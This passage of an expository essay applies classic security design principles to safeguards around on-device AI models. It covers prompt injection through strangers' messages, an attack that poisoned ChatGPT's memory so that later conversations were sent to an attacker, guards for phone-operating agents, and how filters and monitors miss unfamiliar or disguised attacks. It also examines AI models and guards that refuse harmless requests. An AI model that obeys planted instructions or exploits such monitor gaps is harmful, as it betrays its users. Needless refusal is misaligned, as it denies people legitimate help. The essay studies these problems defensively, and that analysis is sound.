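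A language model has no equivalent of that bit. The developer's instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's message reach it as one sequence of tokens. The software can put markers between them, and training can teach the model to treat the text after each marker differently. But this is a trained tendency, like the model's refusals. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently defeated such markers.

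The paper compares this with two older problems. A web browser can usually identify the address a script came from, so it can apply a rule about which addresses to trust. A database can receive a command separately from the data a user typed, so it never runs the data as part of the command. But an instruction in a model's input has no reliable address, and the model has no separate channel for data.

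Apple separates instructions from prompts, which distinguishes the developer from everyone else. The phone assistant also has to distinguish its owner's requests from strangers' messages, and both belong outside the instructions. In a 2026 Apple session transcribed by the website Nonstrict, a speaker says Siri AI handles this by marking the parts of a prompt that may contain untrusted content, a technique known as spotlighting, and by asking the user to confirm some actions. The speaker calls spotlighting probabilistic and confirmation deterministic.

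The surrounding system can identify sources better than the model can, because it fetched the stranger's message and can identify the app and account it came from. Once the system has joined the texts and the model has replied, the system can no longer determine whether a request to send the contact list came from the owner's words or the stranger's. Kim and colleagues' labels avoid this problem by keeping the stranger's words away from the agent that has the owner's rights.

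Another solution is a confirmation button. The owner's touch goes directly to the surrounding system, not through the model, so no wording in a message can forge it. This works for an assistant that requests tools by name, but not for an agent that operates the phone by tapping the screen, because the agent could tap "confirm" itself. The system would then have to distinguish the agent's taps from a person's, or ask for something the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint.

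### Remembered checks in long conversations

Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier access check instead of checking again. They discuss an owner who withdraws someone's access to a file while that person is using it. Letting the person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work.

Each time a model answers, it draws on the whole conversation, including text that a guard approved several turns ago. If the guard reads only the newest message, the system relies on the remembered results of earlier checks for everything else.

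A guard's old verdict can become wrong when the assistant gains new rights. The guard may reasonably pass a stranger's message when the assistant has no tools and only has to summarise it. If the owner then asks for a reply in the same conversation, the assistant can now send messages while the stranger's text is still in its input. A verdict can also become wrong when later text changes the meaning of earlier text, as when someone splits a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. SAFESHIELD judges each request separately, so it does not rely on old verdicts, but it would miss a request split up this way.

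The obvious remedy is to check the whole conversation again before each answer, against the rights the assistant has at that moment. The amount of reading grows quickly. If each of n turns adds k tokens, a guard that reads only new text reads nk tokens in all, while one that rereads everything reads

k × n(n + 1)/2.

Over 20 turns of 200 tokens each, rechecking the whole conversation at every turn means processing 42,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 if each turn is checked only once. A phone model's short context window at least limits how many tokens each check can involve. In an example in Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), the window is 8,192 tokens.

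The same talk introduces a feature that makes old verdicts more likely to go out of date. An app can now change the model's instructions and tools in the middle of a conversation while keeping the history. In Apple's example, an app for craft hobbyists starts in a mode that analyses photographs and switches to one that suggests projects. The developer can also let the model make the switch by calling a tool. Hostile text from the first mode stays in the history when the model receives the second mode's tools. Developers should therefore check the history again at each switch, and should not let the model alone decide when to switch to a mode with riskier tools.

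When an assistant's memory lasts from one conversation to the next, a single missed check can affect every later conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's store of "memories". The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The store was supposed to hold the user's own preferences, so the app gave the planted instructions the user's authority. An assistant with such a memory needs a check both when it writes to the store and when it uses what is stored.

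### Checking each tap

In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a guard for agents that operate apps through the screen. The guard is small enough to run on the phone, so private screens do not have to be sent to a server. Before each action, it receives the owner's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three previous steps and a short record of the task so far. It decides whether the action would violate the owner's authorisation or another rule and whether to block it, then updates the record.

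In one example, the owner authorises a transfer to a number that the agent has to look up in WhatsApp. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and is about to confirm the payment at step 9. By step 6, the three-step history no longer includes the number, so to detect the mistake the guard needs its record of what the owner has authorised, which includes details the agent had to look up. A separate list holds instructions that merely appeared on the screen and actions that conflict with the authorisation.

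The record also lists the operations the agent has completed, so that the agent cannot reuse permission for one payment to make a second. Saltzer and Schroeder required this kind of systematic updating whenever a system remembers the result of a check.

To measure the record's value, the researchers trained versions of the guard with and without parts of the record. Without the part about authorisation, the guard intercepted 73.1% of violations instead of 82.8%, and it interrupted more harmless tasks. They also tested the guards on 35 pairs of steps in which the agent took the same action, once with the owner's authorisation and once without. The guard with the full record classified both steps correctly in 22 pairs, while the guard without the authorisation part did so in 7.

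But the guard rewrites its record at every step, after reading a screen that may contain text from an attacker. If it ever lists an attacker's account number as authorised, it will compare later payments with the wrong number. The separate list is meant to prevent this, but a model with 2 billion parameters has to decide which list each item belongs in.

The main test used 210 sequences of actions that ended in a violation, each paired with a harmless sequence. Most took place in apps that were not in the guard's training data.

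| Guard | Violations intercepted | Harmless tasks interrupted | Median time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 2-billion-parameter model, with instructions but no special training | 64.5% | 75.7% | Not reported |
| MobileGrail, best version | 76.2% | 15.7% | Not reported |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit version with short reasoning | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4.7 s on a phone processor |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model on a server | 95.5% | 7.6% | 5.1 s |

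The best accuracy and the 4.7-second median therefore belong to different versions. With the faster one, checks would add about 42 seconds to a nine-step transfer. This guard checks every action, and the software blocks any that the guard judges unsafe, but the guard still misses or misidentifies more than a quarter of the violations. Gemini does much better, but the phone has to send it every screen.

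In a separate test, the best version guarded an agent that ran on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is far too large for a phone. Across 110 tasks, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because this category included attacks that the guard stopped midway. The agent also completed 58 of its tasks, up from 48. When the guard blocks the agent, it explains what the agent must not do, and the agent can then return to what the owner wanted.

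These tests were not adaptive either. The system that generated the training scenarios learned from earlier attempts which attacks worked on agents, but the main experiments do not include an attacker who writes text to deceive the guard. Such text could reach the guard, because the guard reads the same screens as the agent.

For some actions, an exact rule would be more reliable than a trained judge. If the phone asks for the owner's fingerprint before every payment, the agent cannot complete one unnoticed, even if something on the screen has misled it. However, it is hard to tell whether a tap will make a payment. Zhang, Li and Chen point out that a "Send" button may complete an operation in one app and only open a confirmation page in another. The phone assistant avoids this problem because it requests tools by name and in a fixed format. The surrounding system can therefore apply a rule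 to every request to send a message without interpreting a screenshot.

### What Google and Apple check

Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, runs inside AICore, an Android system service that receives requests from apps. Google engineers Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, explain that safety filters evaluate both the prompt and the result before the app receives the result, as complete mediation requires. The filters supplement the model's refusal training. When Google adapts the model to a particular app, it also includes safety examples suited to that app where they apply.

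Zhang and Couque do not give error rates for the filters. AICore also enforces rules that are much less prone to error. It refuses requests from any app that is not in the foreground and limits how many requests each app can make, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Google's *Gemini Nano* adds that only a full system update can change the list of packages allowed to connect to AICore. Software can determine exactly whether an app is in the foreground or a package is on a list, so these checks can be complete in both senses.

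Apps can also request an answer in pieces as the model writes it. A filter can then check only the text written so far, and the owner may read the start of a harmful answer before the rest makes the harm clear. Checking the whole answer before showing it prevents this but makes the assistant feel slower.

Complete mediation has to cover fallbacks too. Google offers an option that automatically sends requests to a larger model on its servers when Gemini Nano is unavailable, and a developer who uses this option has to apply suitable checks to that route.

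Google now provides tool-calling loops for apps on the phone, which let the model use one tool after another. Its documentation makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps. The app itself has to check whether a tool call is authorised, because a filter for harmful content cannot determine this. For example, a message containing the owner's contact list may contain no harmful words.

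Apple's guardrails check the developer's instructions and the model's tool calls as well as prompts and answers. These checks again look for harmful content, so they do not establish who authorised a tool call. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session for developers, deals with that problem. According to Apple's summary, developers should identify untrusted sources of text and risky actions, and can then insert security checkpoints into the agent's run.

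A blog post about the session, *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, describes two of these checkpoints. One intercepts every tool call before it runs and lets the app block it. The other lets the app rewrite the conversation each time before the model reads it, for example to mark untrusted text or remove personal data. The post quotes Apple's advice to start with deterministic measures, because their guarantees are easier to audit, and then add probabilistic ones.

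The phone assistant's developer can use the tool-call checkpoint to enforce exact rules, such as asking the owner before the assistant messages an unknown number or adds a contact. Apple provides the interception, but the developer has to write the rules.

Apple's content checks do not cover every case by default. *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* mentions an option to turn the guardrails off. If an app did this while summarising a stranger's messages, only the model's refusals could prevent a harmful summary, though a checkpoint on tool calls would still work. The on-device model that Apple introduced in 2026 also accepts images, so a check that read only text would miss an instruction in a photograph. The framework now lets an app replace Apple's model with another company's, and a developer who does so has to find out whether Apple's guardrails still apply to the new model's inputs and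 answers.

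## Fail-safe defaults and false refusals

A guard that checks every request still needs a rule for requests that match nothing on its lists. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the designer lists the conditions that permit access, and the guard refuses every other request. They credit the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

Most content filters work the other way round. They list what is forbidden, either as written patterns or as examples for training a classifier, and admit the rest. If P is the set of requests that somebody has listed as permitted, and F the set that somebody has listed as forbidden, the two rules for a request x are:

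- default denial: admit x only if x is in P;
- default permission: admit x unless x is in F.

A default-deny rule refuses any request that is not on a list of permitted requests, while a default-allow rule grants any request that is not on a list of forbidden ones. If no request is on both lists, the two rules differ only on requests that are on neither. In a file system, these are requests for the few files an administrator forgot to list, but in conversation they include nearly everything people say.

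### SAFESHIELD's admission rule

SAFESHIELD, the system of checks that Zhou and colleagues built around a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, has lists of both kinds. Its input check works like this:

| Request matches a harmless pattern | Request triggers a forbidden pattern or the attack classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Admit |
| No | Yes | Reject |
| No | No | Admit |

SAFESHIELD's harmless patterns look like a list of permissions but work as exceptions to a list of exclusions, because a match matters only when another check would have rejected the request. If all the patterns were deleted, SAFESHIELD would still admit every request that no other check rejected, whereas a system with default denial would admit nothing without its list of permissions. Requests that nobody anticipated fall under the last row and are admitted.

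Zhou and colleagues print two entries from the system's log. One records a rejected attempt to override the system's instructions and includes the rule that blocked it. The other records the question "What is the capital of France?", and its rule field is blank. No rule permitted the question, but the system answered it because none forbade it.

A developer could make the check fail-safe by changing the last row to "reject". The question about France, and every other question an owner might ask, would then need its own harmless pattern.

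SAFESHIELD also permits by default when it searches for evidence. If it finds no passage that matches a factual question closely enough, the model answers anyway from what it learned in training. The later check on whether the passages support the answer does not run, because there are none to check. A fail-safe version would tell the owner that it had found nothing.

### Error rates when most requests are harmless

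Zhou and colleagues tested their filtering on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a public Anthropic data set. They compared it with the bare Qwen3 model, which could only refuse, and with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, set up around the same model. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 1,000 requests of which 10 are harmful:

| System | Harmful blocked | Harmless allowed | Accuracy in the test | Blocked out of 10 harmful | Blocked out of 990 harmless |
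|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 69.0% | 98.5% | 83.75% | 7 | 15 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 5 | 0 |
| SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 89.5% | 88.75% | 9 | 104 |

Half of the test prompts were harmful, whereas most phone owners rarely ask for anything harmful. The figure of 1% is only an assumption, but it changes the picture a great deal. SAFESHIELD would block about 113 requests, and only one in 13 of them would be harmful. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share t of the harmful requests and f of the harmless ones, then the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

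πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Overlooking π, the share of queries that are malicious, is known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, assumes that π is 8% and gives an example in which only 44% of flagged queries would be malicious. SAFESHIELD's rates give 42% at the same π.

The ranking by accuracy also reverses if 1% of requests are harmful. SAFESHIELD would then handle 89.5% of requests correctly and the bare model 98.2%. A filter that admitted every request would score 99%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. It gives the same weight to blocking a request for a recipe as to answering a question about explosives.

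A developer can instead weigh the extra protection against the extra false refusals. Compared with the bare model, SAFESHIELD stops about two more harmful requests in every thousand and blocks 89 more harmless ones, or about 47 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That trade-off may be acceptable when the harmful request is for bomb-making instructions, but it is hard to justify when the request is for a lobbying letter.

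These rates are rough because each comes from only 200 prompts. NeMo blocked none of the harmless prompts, but a system that wrongly refuses 1.5% of harmless prompts on average would also block none of 200 about one time in 20. NeMo also blocked fewer harmful prompts than the bare model did, which is odd because NeMo adds checks to that model.

When SAFESHIELD recorded the input check's rejections without enforcing them, the false refusal rate fell only from 10.0% to 9.5%. The bare model refused just 1.5% of the same harmless prompts. Most of the false refusals therefore probably came from the checks on the answer, and a developer who wanted fewer of them should start with those checks.

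### Who notices a mistake

Saltzer and Schroeder preferred denial partly because a person wrongly shut out will complain, while a person wrongly let in has no reason to.

Developers who use Apple's on-device model have noticed wrong denials. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer reports guardrail errors on more than half of the prompts for a camping assistant, including questions about purifying water. Another found that a beta version blocked "What is the capital of France?" but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next beta answered both. In another thread, *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer learned from users' complaints that a feature had stopped working, then found that the guardrails were blocking requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier.

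Saltzer and Schroeder observe that people quickly notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access but may not notice when it wrongly allows it. This fits a learned filter well, because a jailbreaker who obtains a forbidden answer does not report it.

In 1975, though, an administrator could answer a complaint by adding one name to one list, which let in only that person. The maker of a learned filter has to retrain it or move its threshold, and either change also affects requests that nobody complained about. Apple's engineer sensibly asks developers to send in prompts that the guardrails wrongly blocked, but a maker who heard only such complaints would keep loosening the filter without learning that it had begun to admit harmful requests. The maker can guard against this by testing the filter on a fixed set of harmful requests after every change.

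Some wrong denials also go unnoticed. In its 2025 talk on prompt design, Apple tells developers that a feature that acts without a user's request can ignore a guardrail error. Suppose the phone assistant summarises new messages on its own, and the guard wrongly blocks one. The owner sees no summary and no error, and may never learn that the message mattered. A short note saying that the assistant could not summarise the message would make the mistake visible.

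### False refusals in small models

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) reports an independent audit of the 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to app developers. When asked to summarise 310 harmless texts, including emails and news, the model refused 57 (18.4%). Three open models of similar size, from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, refused none.

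The Apple model readily refused summary requests, but it was not cautious in general. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, and it confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 other questions that rested on a false premise, such as the existence of something made up.

Apple offers a permissive mode for apps that transform existing text, and Pandey and colleagues found that turning it on changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts. They conclude that a wrong setting was not the cause. But they generally used guided generation, which forces the model's output into a fixed structure. The developer says in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that the permissive mode does not apply to guided generation, so the guard may have stayed on throughout their test.

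The model itself can also cause false refusals. In *Foundation Models*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer describes an app that summarises users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data. After an update to a beta of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt, although the guard passed them. *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* describes a similar increase in refusals after an earlier update. Measurements of false refusals on one version of the system may therefore not hold for the next.

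Newer models sometimes refuse more harmless requests than older ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to take on the viewpoint of people from various social groups. Later Llama models made fewer false refusals than earlier ones, but Gemma 2 models made more than the first Gemma models. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which is slightly too large to count as a small model, refused 13% of the harmless requests in a task about judging offensiveness.

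The wording of the safety training causes some false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on three kinds of answer to harmful requests: a statement of refusal, an explanation of the reasons, or both. Any training that included the statement raised false refusals, while training on explanations alone led to the fewest, with about the same safety. This held for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (3 billion). The length of the training answers does not explain the difference, since answers with both parts were the longest and led to almost as many false refusals as the statement alone. A model may learn to give a stock refusal whenever a request contains an alarming word, but it can hardly explain why a request is harmful without considering what the user is asking for.

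Separate guards make the same kind of mistake. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that guards often reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text. A guard's false refusal rate is of little use without the share of harmful requests it catches at the same setting. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other guards did better, with GradSafe rejecting three and JBShield rejecting one. The paper attributes the lower counts to more permissive rules, which also stopped fewer attacks.

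### A filter trained only on safe requests

Nobody can list every permitted request, but a program could learn what permitted requests are generally like. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a filter called T3 to do this, using about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones.

Three models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. T3 measures how near a new prompt lies to the safe examples and flags it if it is too far away. This is a statistical form of default denial, because T3 accepts a prompt only if it resembles something permitted. Like the original principle, it needs no list of attacks and can reject new ones.

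Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold so that T3 caught 95% of the harmful texts in each test, and counted the safe prompts that it flagged by mistake. The better of T3's two versions in each test gave these results:

| Harmful texts to catch | Safe prompts flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 2.0% |
| Harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 15.8% |
| Jailbreak tests (JailbreakBench) | 45.4% |
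| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 58.5% |

T3 works very well on offensive posts, which don't resemble requests to an assistant. It works badly on HarmBench, where a harmful request can be phrased just like a harmless one. At that setting, T3 would block about 579 of the 990 harmless requests in the earlier example to catch nine or ten harmful ones.

Whether a prompt is typical doesn't determine whether it should be permitted. A calm question about making explosives is typical in form, while an owner's question about a rare illness may not be. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, T3 made mistakes on 22% to 25% of prompts, compared with 15% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard. In the tests in the table, the safe prompts came from the same collections as T3's training examples, so a phone owner's writing would probably trigger it more often.

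### Where a phone can refuse by default

Default denial works only if someone can list what is permitted. That is possible for several parts of a phone assistant, but not for open conversation.

Apple suggests that an app let users choose from a list of built-in prompts, which gives the developer "complete control over the prompts". Users can't ask for anything that isn't on the list. Apple acknowledges that this is less flexible than free typing, and it suits a summary button better than a chat. The list restricts only the user's own words, so a stranger's message still reaches the model when the user presses the button.

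The system around the model can keep a short list of allowed tool commands and reject any other command the model produces. If the developer forgets to list a command, the assistant cannot use it, and the first owner who needs it will complain, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder expected such mistakes to be found.

Guided generation lets a developer restrict a model's output to a number, a list or some other structure. How much this excludes depends on the structure, since a free-text field can still contain bomb-making instructions. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer proposes a much stricter format, in which the model outputs only the type of item to display and a verified identification number, and the app fills in the player's details. This would prevent the model from writing a harmful sentence, though it could still show the wrong player.

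A single-purpose assistant, such as one for banking, can match each request to one of a fixed set of tasks and decline any request that fits none. Zhou and colleagues tested such a classifier on 2,002 banking queries with 77 possible intents. It chose correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the bare model. A wrong choice leads to another permitted task, which limits the damage. But every test query had one of the 77 intents, so the result does not measure how well the classifier would reject requests outside them.

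A check can also crash, time out or fail to load, so the software needs a default for those cases. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to its Guardrails library, describes two settings. In "fail-safe" mode, the default, the software treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing and lets the request go ahead. In "fail-secure" mode, which a developer has to switch on, the software raises an error.

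These names reverse the 1975 usage. Saltzer and Schroeder would have called the second setting fail-safe, and the first has the fault they warned about. If a developer misspells the name of the model that a check depends on (OpenAI gives a similar example), the app keeps running without the check, and nobody has any reason to notice.

Stopping the assistant whenever the guard fails can also do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denying authorised people the use of a system as a security violation, and an attacker who could crash the guard with a peculiar message could shut down the assistant. The phone can avoid most of this harm by denying the model's access but not the owner's. If the guard fails on a stranger's message, the phone can show the original text without a summary. If it fails before the assistant sends something, the phone can leave the draft for the owner to send.

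### Withholding uncertain answers

Papernot's example of a fail-safe default in machine learning is a system that withholds low-confidence predictions. Papernot also states the main objection, that an attacker will probably adapt to the threshold. If the system releases answers above 90% confidence, the attacker keeps changing the input until an answer passes. The threshold makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

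On a small model, the threshold may fail even without an attacker. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model to rate its confidence in its answers to factual questions, and the average rating was 98.8 out of 100. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 47% of the time, counting ties as half. That is no better than chance, so no threshold on these ratings can separate correct answers from wrong ones.

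Asking the model several times worked much better. Pandey and colleagues had it answer each question five times and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. Out of every 100 factual questions, the results were roughly:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Answer only if the five agree | 23 | 5 | 72 |

This is a fail-safe default because the software releases nothing without a positive reason. It removes most of the errors, but it withholds almost half of the correct answers and uses about five times as much computation, which drains a phone's battery.

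Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree also protects against ignorance more than against misuse. If a jailbreak works on a model that knows how to make explosives, the model could give the same correct instructions five times. That agreement would be evidence that the instructions are correct, but not that the user should have them.

### Users who do not want the protection

False refusals are also relevant to psychological acceptability, the principle that protection should be easy to use correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind a user who has files to protect, wants the mechanism to work, and would use it incorrectly only through error or impatience.

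The phone's owner is such a user when the threat is prompt injection. In a jailbreak, however, the user is the attacker and wants the model to comply, which a better interface will not change.

The principle still matters for jailbreaks because of honest users. They gain nothing directly from a guard against jailbreaks and experience it only as false refusals, and they or their app's developer can often do without it. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer calls the framework essentially useless for a production app if it fails half the time. Another hit the guardrails while testing an app with personal journal content that mentioned a violent crime against a friend, and considers falling back on a downloaded model whenever that happens. These remarks do not measure how many people leave.

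Apple's settings can also lead developers to choose the less safe design. According to *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer wanted to use the permissive mode because the guardrails had blocked a harmless sporting name, but the mode works for plain text and not for guided generation. Such a developer can keep the tight output format of guided generation and accept the false refusals, or remove them by using the permissive mode and letting the model write freely.

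Each app that drops the guard lowers the share of requests that the guard checks. Suppose half of all apps dropped SAFESHIELD and relied on the bare Qwen3 model. If harmful requests were spread evenly across apps, the share blocked would fall from 88% to 78.5%. But a jailbreaker can choose an unguarded app, where only 69% of harmful requests would be blocked.

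## Economy of mechanism and the size of a safeguard

A phone maker has a practical reason to keep safeguards small, because developers are less likely to drop a safeguard that needs little memory and time. Saltzer and Schroeder instead wanted small mechanisms because reviewers have to read the software line by line to find the mistakes that ordinary use doesn't reveal. They call this kind of work certifying, which means checking that a mechanism is accurate, correct and complete.

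The same reason applies to a phone assistant. An owner who asks only for recipes and summaries will never discover that a certain wording makes the assistant explain explosives.

### Three meanings of "small"

A safeguard can be small because it has few parameters, takes little compute to run, or is simple enough for a person to read and work out what it will do. Economy of mechanism refers to the last of these. A safeguard with few parameters that takes little compute can still be hard to understand, just as a very short program can be too cryptic to follow.

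Even the number of parameters can be misleading. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard model as quantized from 14 billion parameters to 3.3 billion. But quantization does not remove parameters, so the guard presumably still has 14 billion and takes up about as much memory as an uncompressed model of 3.3 billion. A reviewer would have just as much to inspect as before.

The table below compares four safeguards. The figures for the first two come from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), and the overhead of the other two comes from *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026).

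| Safeguard | Size | Running cost | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A list of patterns | Under 1 ms per prompt | Every rule |
| Word-count classifier | About 15,000 weights | 3.4 ms per prompt on a server's ordinary processor | The weight of every word |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion parameters | 2.45 billion operations per token | The list of forbidden categories |
| Soft prompt for a 1-billion-parameter Llama | 100 vectors, about 205,000 numbers | 0.2 billion extra operations per token | Nothing meaningful |

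Pattern rules come closest to the small, simple design that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted. Zhou and colleagues' SAFESHIELD stores them outside the model, in a configuration that the app's developer controls. A reviewer can work out what each rule will match, and the developer can correct a rule without retraining anything.

The word-count classifier stores a weight for each word or pair of words and adds up the weights for those in the prompt. A reviewer can look up the weight of any word but will find it hard to judge whether that weight is right.

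Llama Guard works from a list of forbidden categories written in English. A reviewer can learn from the list what the guard is supposed to catch, but not which texts it will place in each category. When Majhi and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter version on jailbreaks, it caught almost none. A reviewer could have predicted that failure from the list, because its 14 categories cover harmful subjects such as weapons but not attempts to override a model's instructions.

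### A guard compressed into 100 vectors

Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm wanted the benefit of a guard model without the extra memory and computation. They first measured the usual arrangement, in which a guard replaces unsafe answers with a stock refusal. Adding Llama Guard 3 to a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests, from 71% to 99%. But it also doubled the memory needed and raised the number of operations per token from 2.15 billion to 4.60 billion. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the size of the phone assistant's model, the same guard adds only about 39% to the computation.

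Their replacement is a soft prompt. Software normally converts each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, before the model processes it. A soft prompt consists of vectors that training sets directly, so they need not correspond to any words. The phone puts 100 of them in front of the user's request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This adds less than 1% to memory use and just under 10% to computation.

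The training program repeats three steps:

1. The model answers a training prompt without the soft prompt.
2. The guard estimates the probability α that this answer is safe.
3. The program adjusts the vectors to make the model more likely to give the same answer if α is high, or the stock refusal if α is low.

If q₁ is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives the original answer, and q₂ the probability that it gives the refusal, the program tries to maximise

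α × min(0, log(q₁/α)) + (1 − α) × min(0, log(q₂/(1 − α))).

Each half of the formula is negative until its probability reaches the guard's estimate, and zero from then on. When α is 0.9, keeping the original answer has nine times the weight of learning to refuse. The researchers used 10,000 prompts from the public BeaverTails collection and didn't need anyone to label them because the guard supplied the judgements.

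The soft prompt improved the safety score on HarmBench by 20%, presumably meaning percentage points, for both the 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. On 500 jailbreak prompts from other collections, the gain was a little over 5 points. Other results, apparently all for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, were:

| Measure | Model alone | With soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers under a widely shared type of jailbreak | 37% | 77% |
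| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 68.9% | 65.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 27.3% | 36.1% |

The researchers measured the IFEval and GSM8K losses on an actual phone. The guard caused the rise in false refusals, since the model and guard together refused 35.9% of the same harmless prompts. The paper presents as a success one refusal to answer how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago, a question a historian might well ask.

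The safety gain also depends on which model judges the answers. The main results used a larger Llama Guard from the same family as the guard that trained the soft prompt, so the two probably share some criteria for what is unsafe. When Alfarra and colleagues used IBM's Granite Guardian as the judge, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 95.75% on HarmBench without the soft prompt and 98.5% with it, a gain of 11 requests out of 400. The smaller Llama, without any safeguard, scored 92.25% under Granite Guardian and 71% under Llama Guard, so the judges disagreed about much of the harm that the soft prompt removed.

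Alfarra and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the guarded pair and the model with the soft prompt can differ. For any one prompt, let D be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. If each response gets a score from −1 to 1, the two average scores can differ by at most 2D, or 0.1 when D is 0.05. The guarantee only compares the soft prompt with the guarded pair, so it doesn't cover harmful answers that the guard itself would miss. Training also reduces D on average over the training prompts, but an attacker can look for a prompt on which D is large.

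### Why the vectors defeat inspection

The soft prompt is tiny, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing about its behaviour from its numbers. The researchers trained a second version with a different measure of distance from the guarded pair. It had the same number of vectors, a similar safety score and a slightly smaller loss on IFEval, but it refused 84.6% of the harmless prompts. They also placed 100 random vectors in front of the smaller Llama, and its safety score on HarmBench fell from 71% to 49.75%.

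Someone comparing these sets of numbers could not tell without tests which one made the model safer, which made it refuse nearly everything and which did harm. Finding the ordinary word closest to each vector may not help, because the training does not require the vectors to be close to words with a relevant meaning.

The soft prompt is also not independent of the model it is supposed to restrain. Like a safety reminder, it can only influence what the model writes. Removing the guard leaves fewer components to attack, which Alfarra and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also removes the component that could block an answer after the model had written it. They concede that an attacker with the model's weights could probably defeat the soft prompt, and suggest combining it with a lightweight monitor.

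### Counting words on an ordinary processor

A word-count classifier could be such a monitor. Majhi and colleagues compared several with neural networks that need a graphics processor, using 43,523 prompts from nine public sources. They report F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

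In the first test, training and test prompts came from the same nine sources. In the second, the test prompts came from five sources that the researchers had kept out of the training set. The third used prompts from the first test with altered spelling and invisible characters. The second test is almost all attacks (3,196 out of 3,296 prompts), so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. Recall is more informative there:

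| Classifier | Familiar sources (F1) | Unfamiliar sources (recall) | Disguised text (F1) | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, simple weights | 0.964 | 27.0% | 0.910 | 3.4 ms |
| Word counts, decision trees | 0.968 | 26.0% | 0.948 | 49.4 ms |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 | 48.5 ms on a graphics processor |

A safeguard that adds up word weights works almost as well on familiar attacks as a neural network with 2 billion parameters, and it handles disguised text much better. However, it misses nearly three quarters of unfamiliar attacks.

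The classifiers can also be wrong with high confidence. The version with decision trees confidently labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless. This undermines the common plan of using a small classifier first and sending only doubtful prompts to a larger one, because the small classifier doesn't mark these attacks as doubtful. When Majhi and colleagues built such a system, the larger classifier caught only 397 of the 2,307 attacks that the first had confidently missed.

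That larger classifier, a 130-million-parameter network called Mamba, caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks when it ran alone. But its precision implies that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The researchers seem to have used one trained version for all three tests, so it may have been trained on prompts from the supposedly unfamiliar sources.

The word-count classifiers fail because words missing from the training prompts carry almost no weight. This is a serious weakness, but a reviewer can find it by checking which words the list contains, before an attacker exploits it. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this benefit from a simple mechanism. The version with simple weights is easier to inspect than the version with decision trees, which combines the word counts in a far more complicated way and scores 0.004 higher on familiar attacks.

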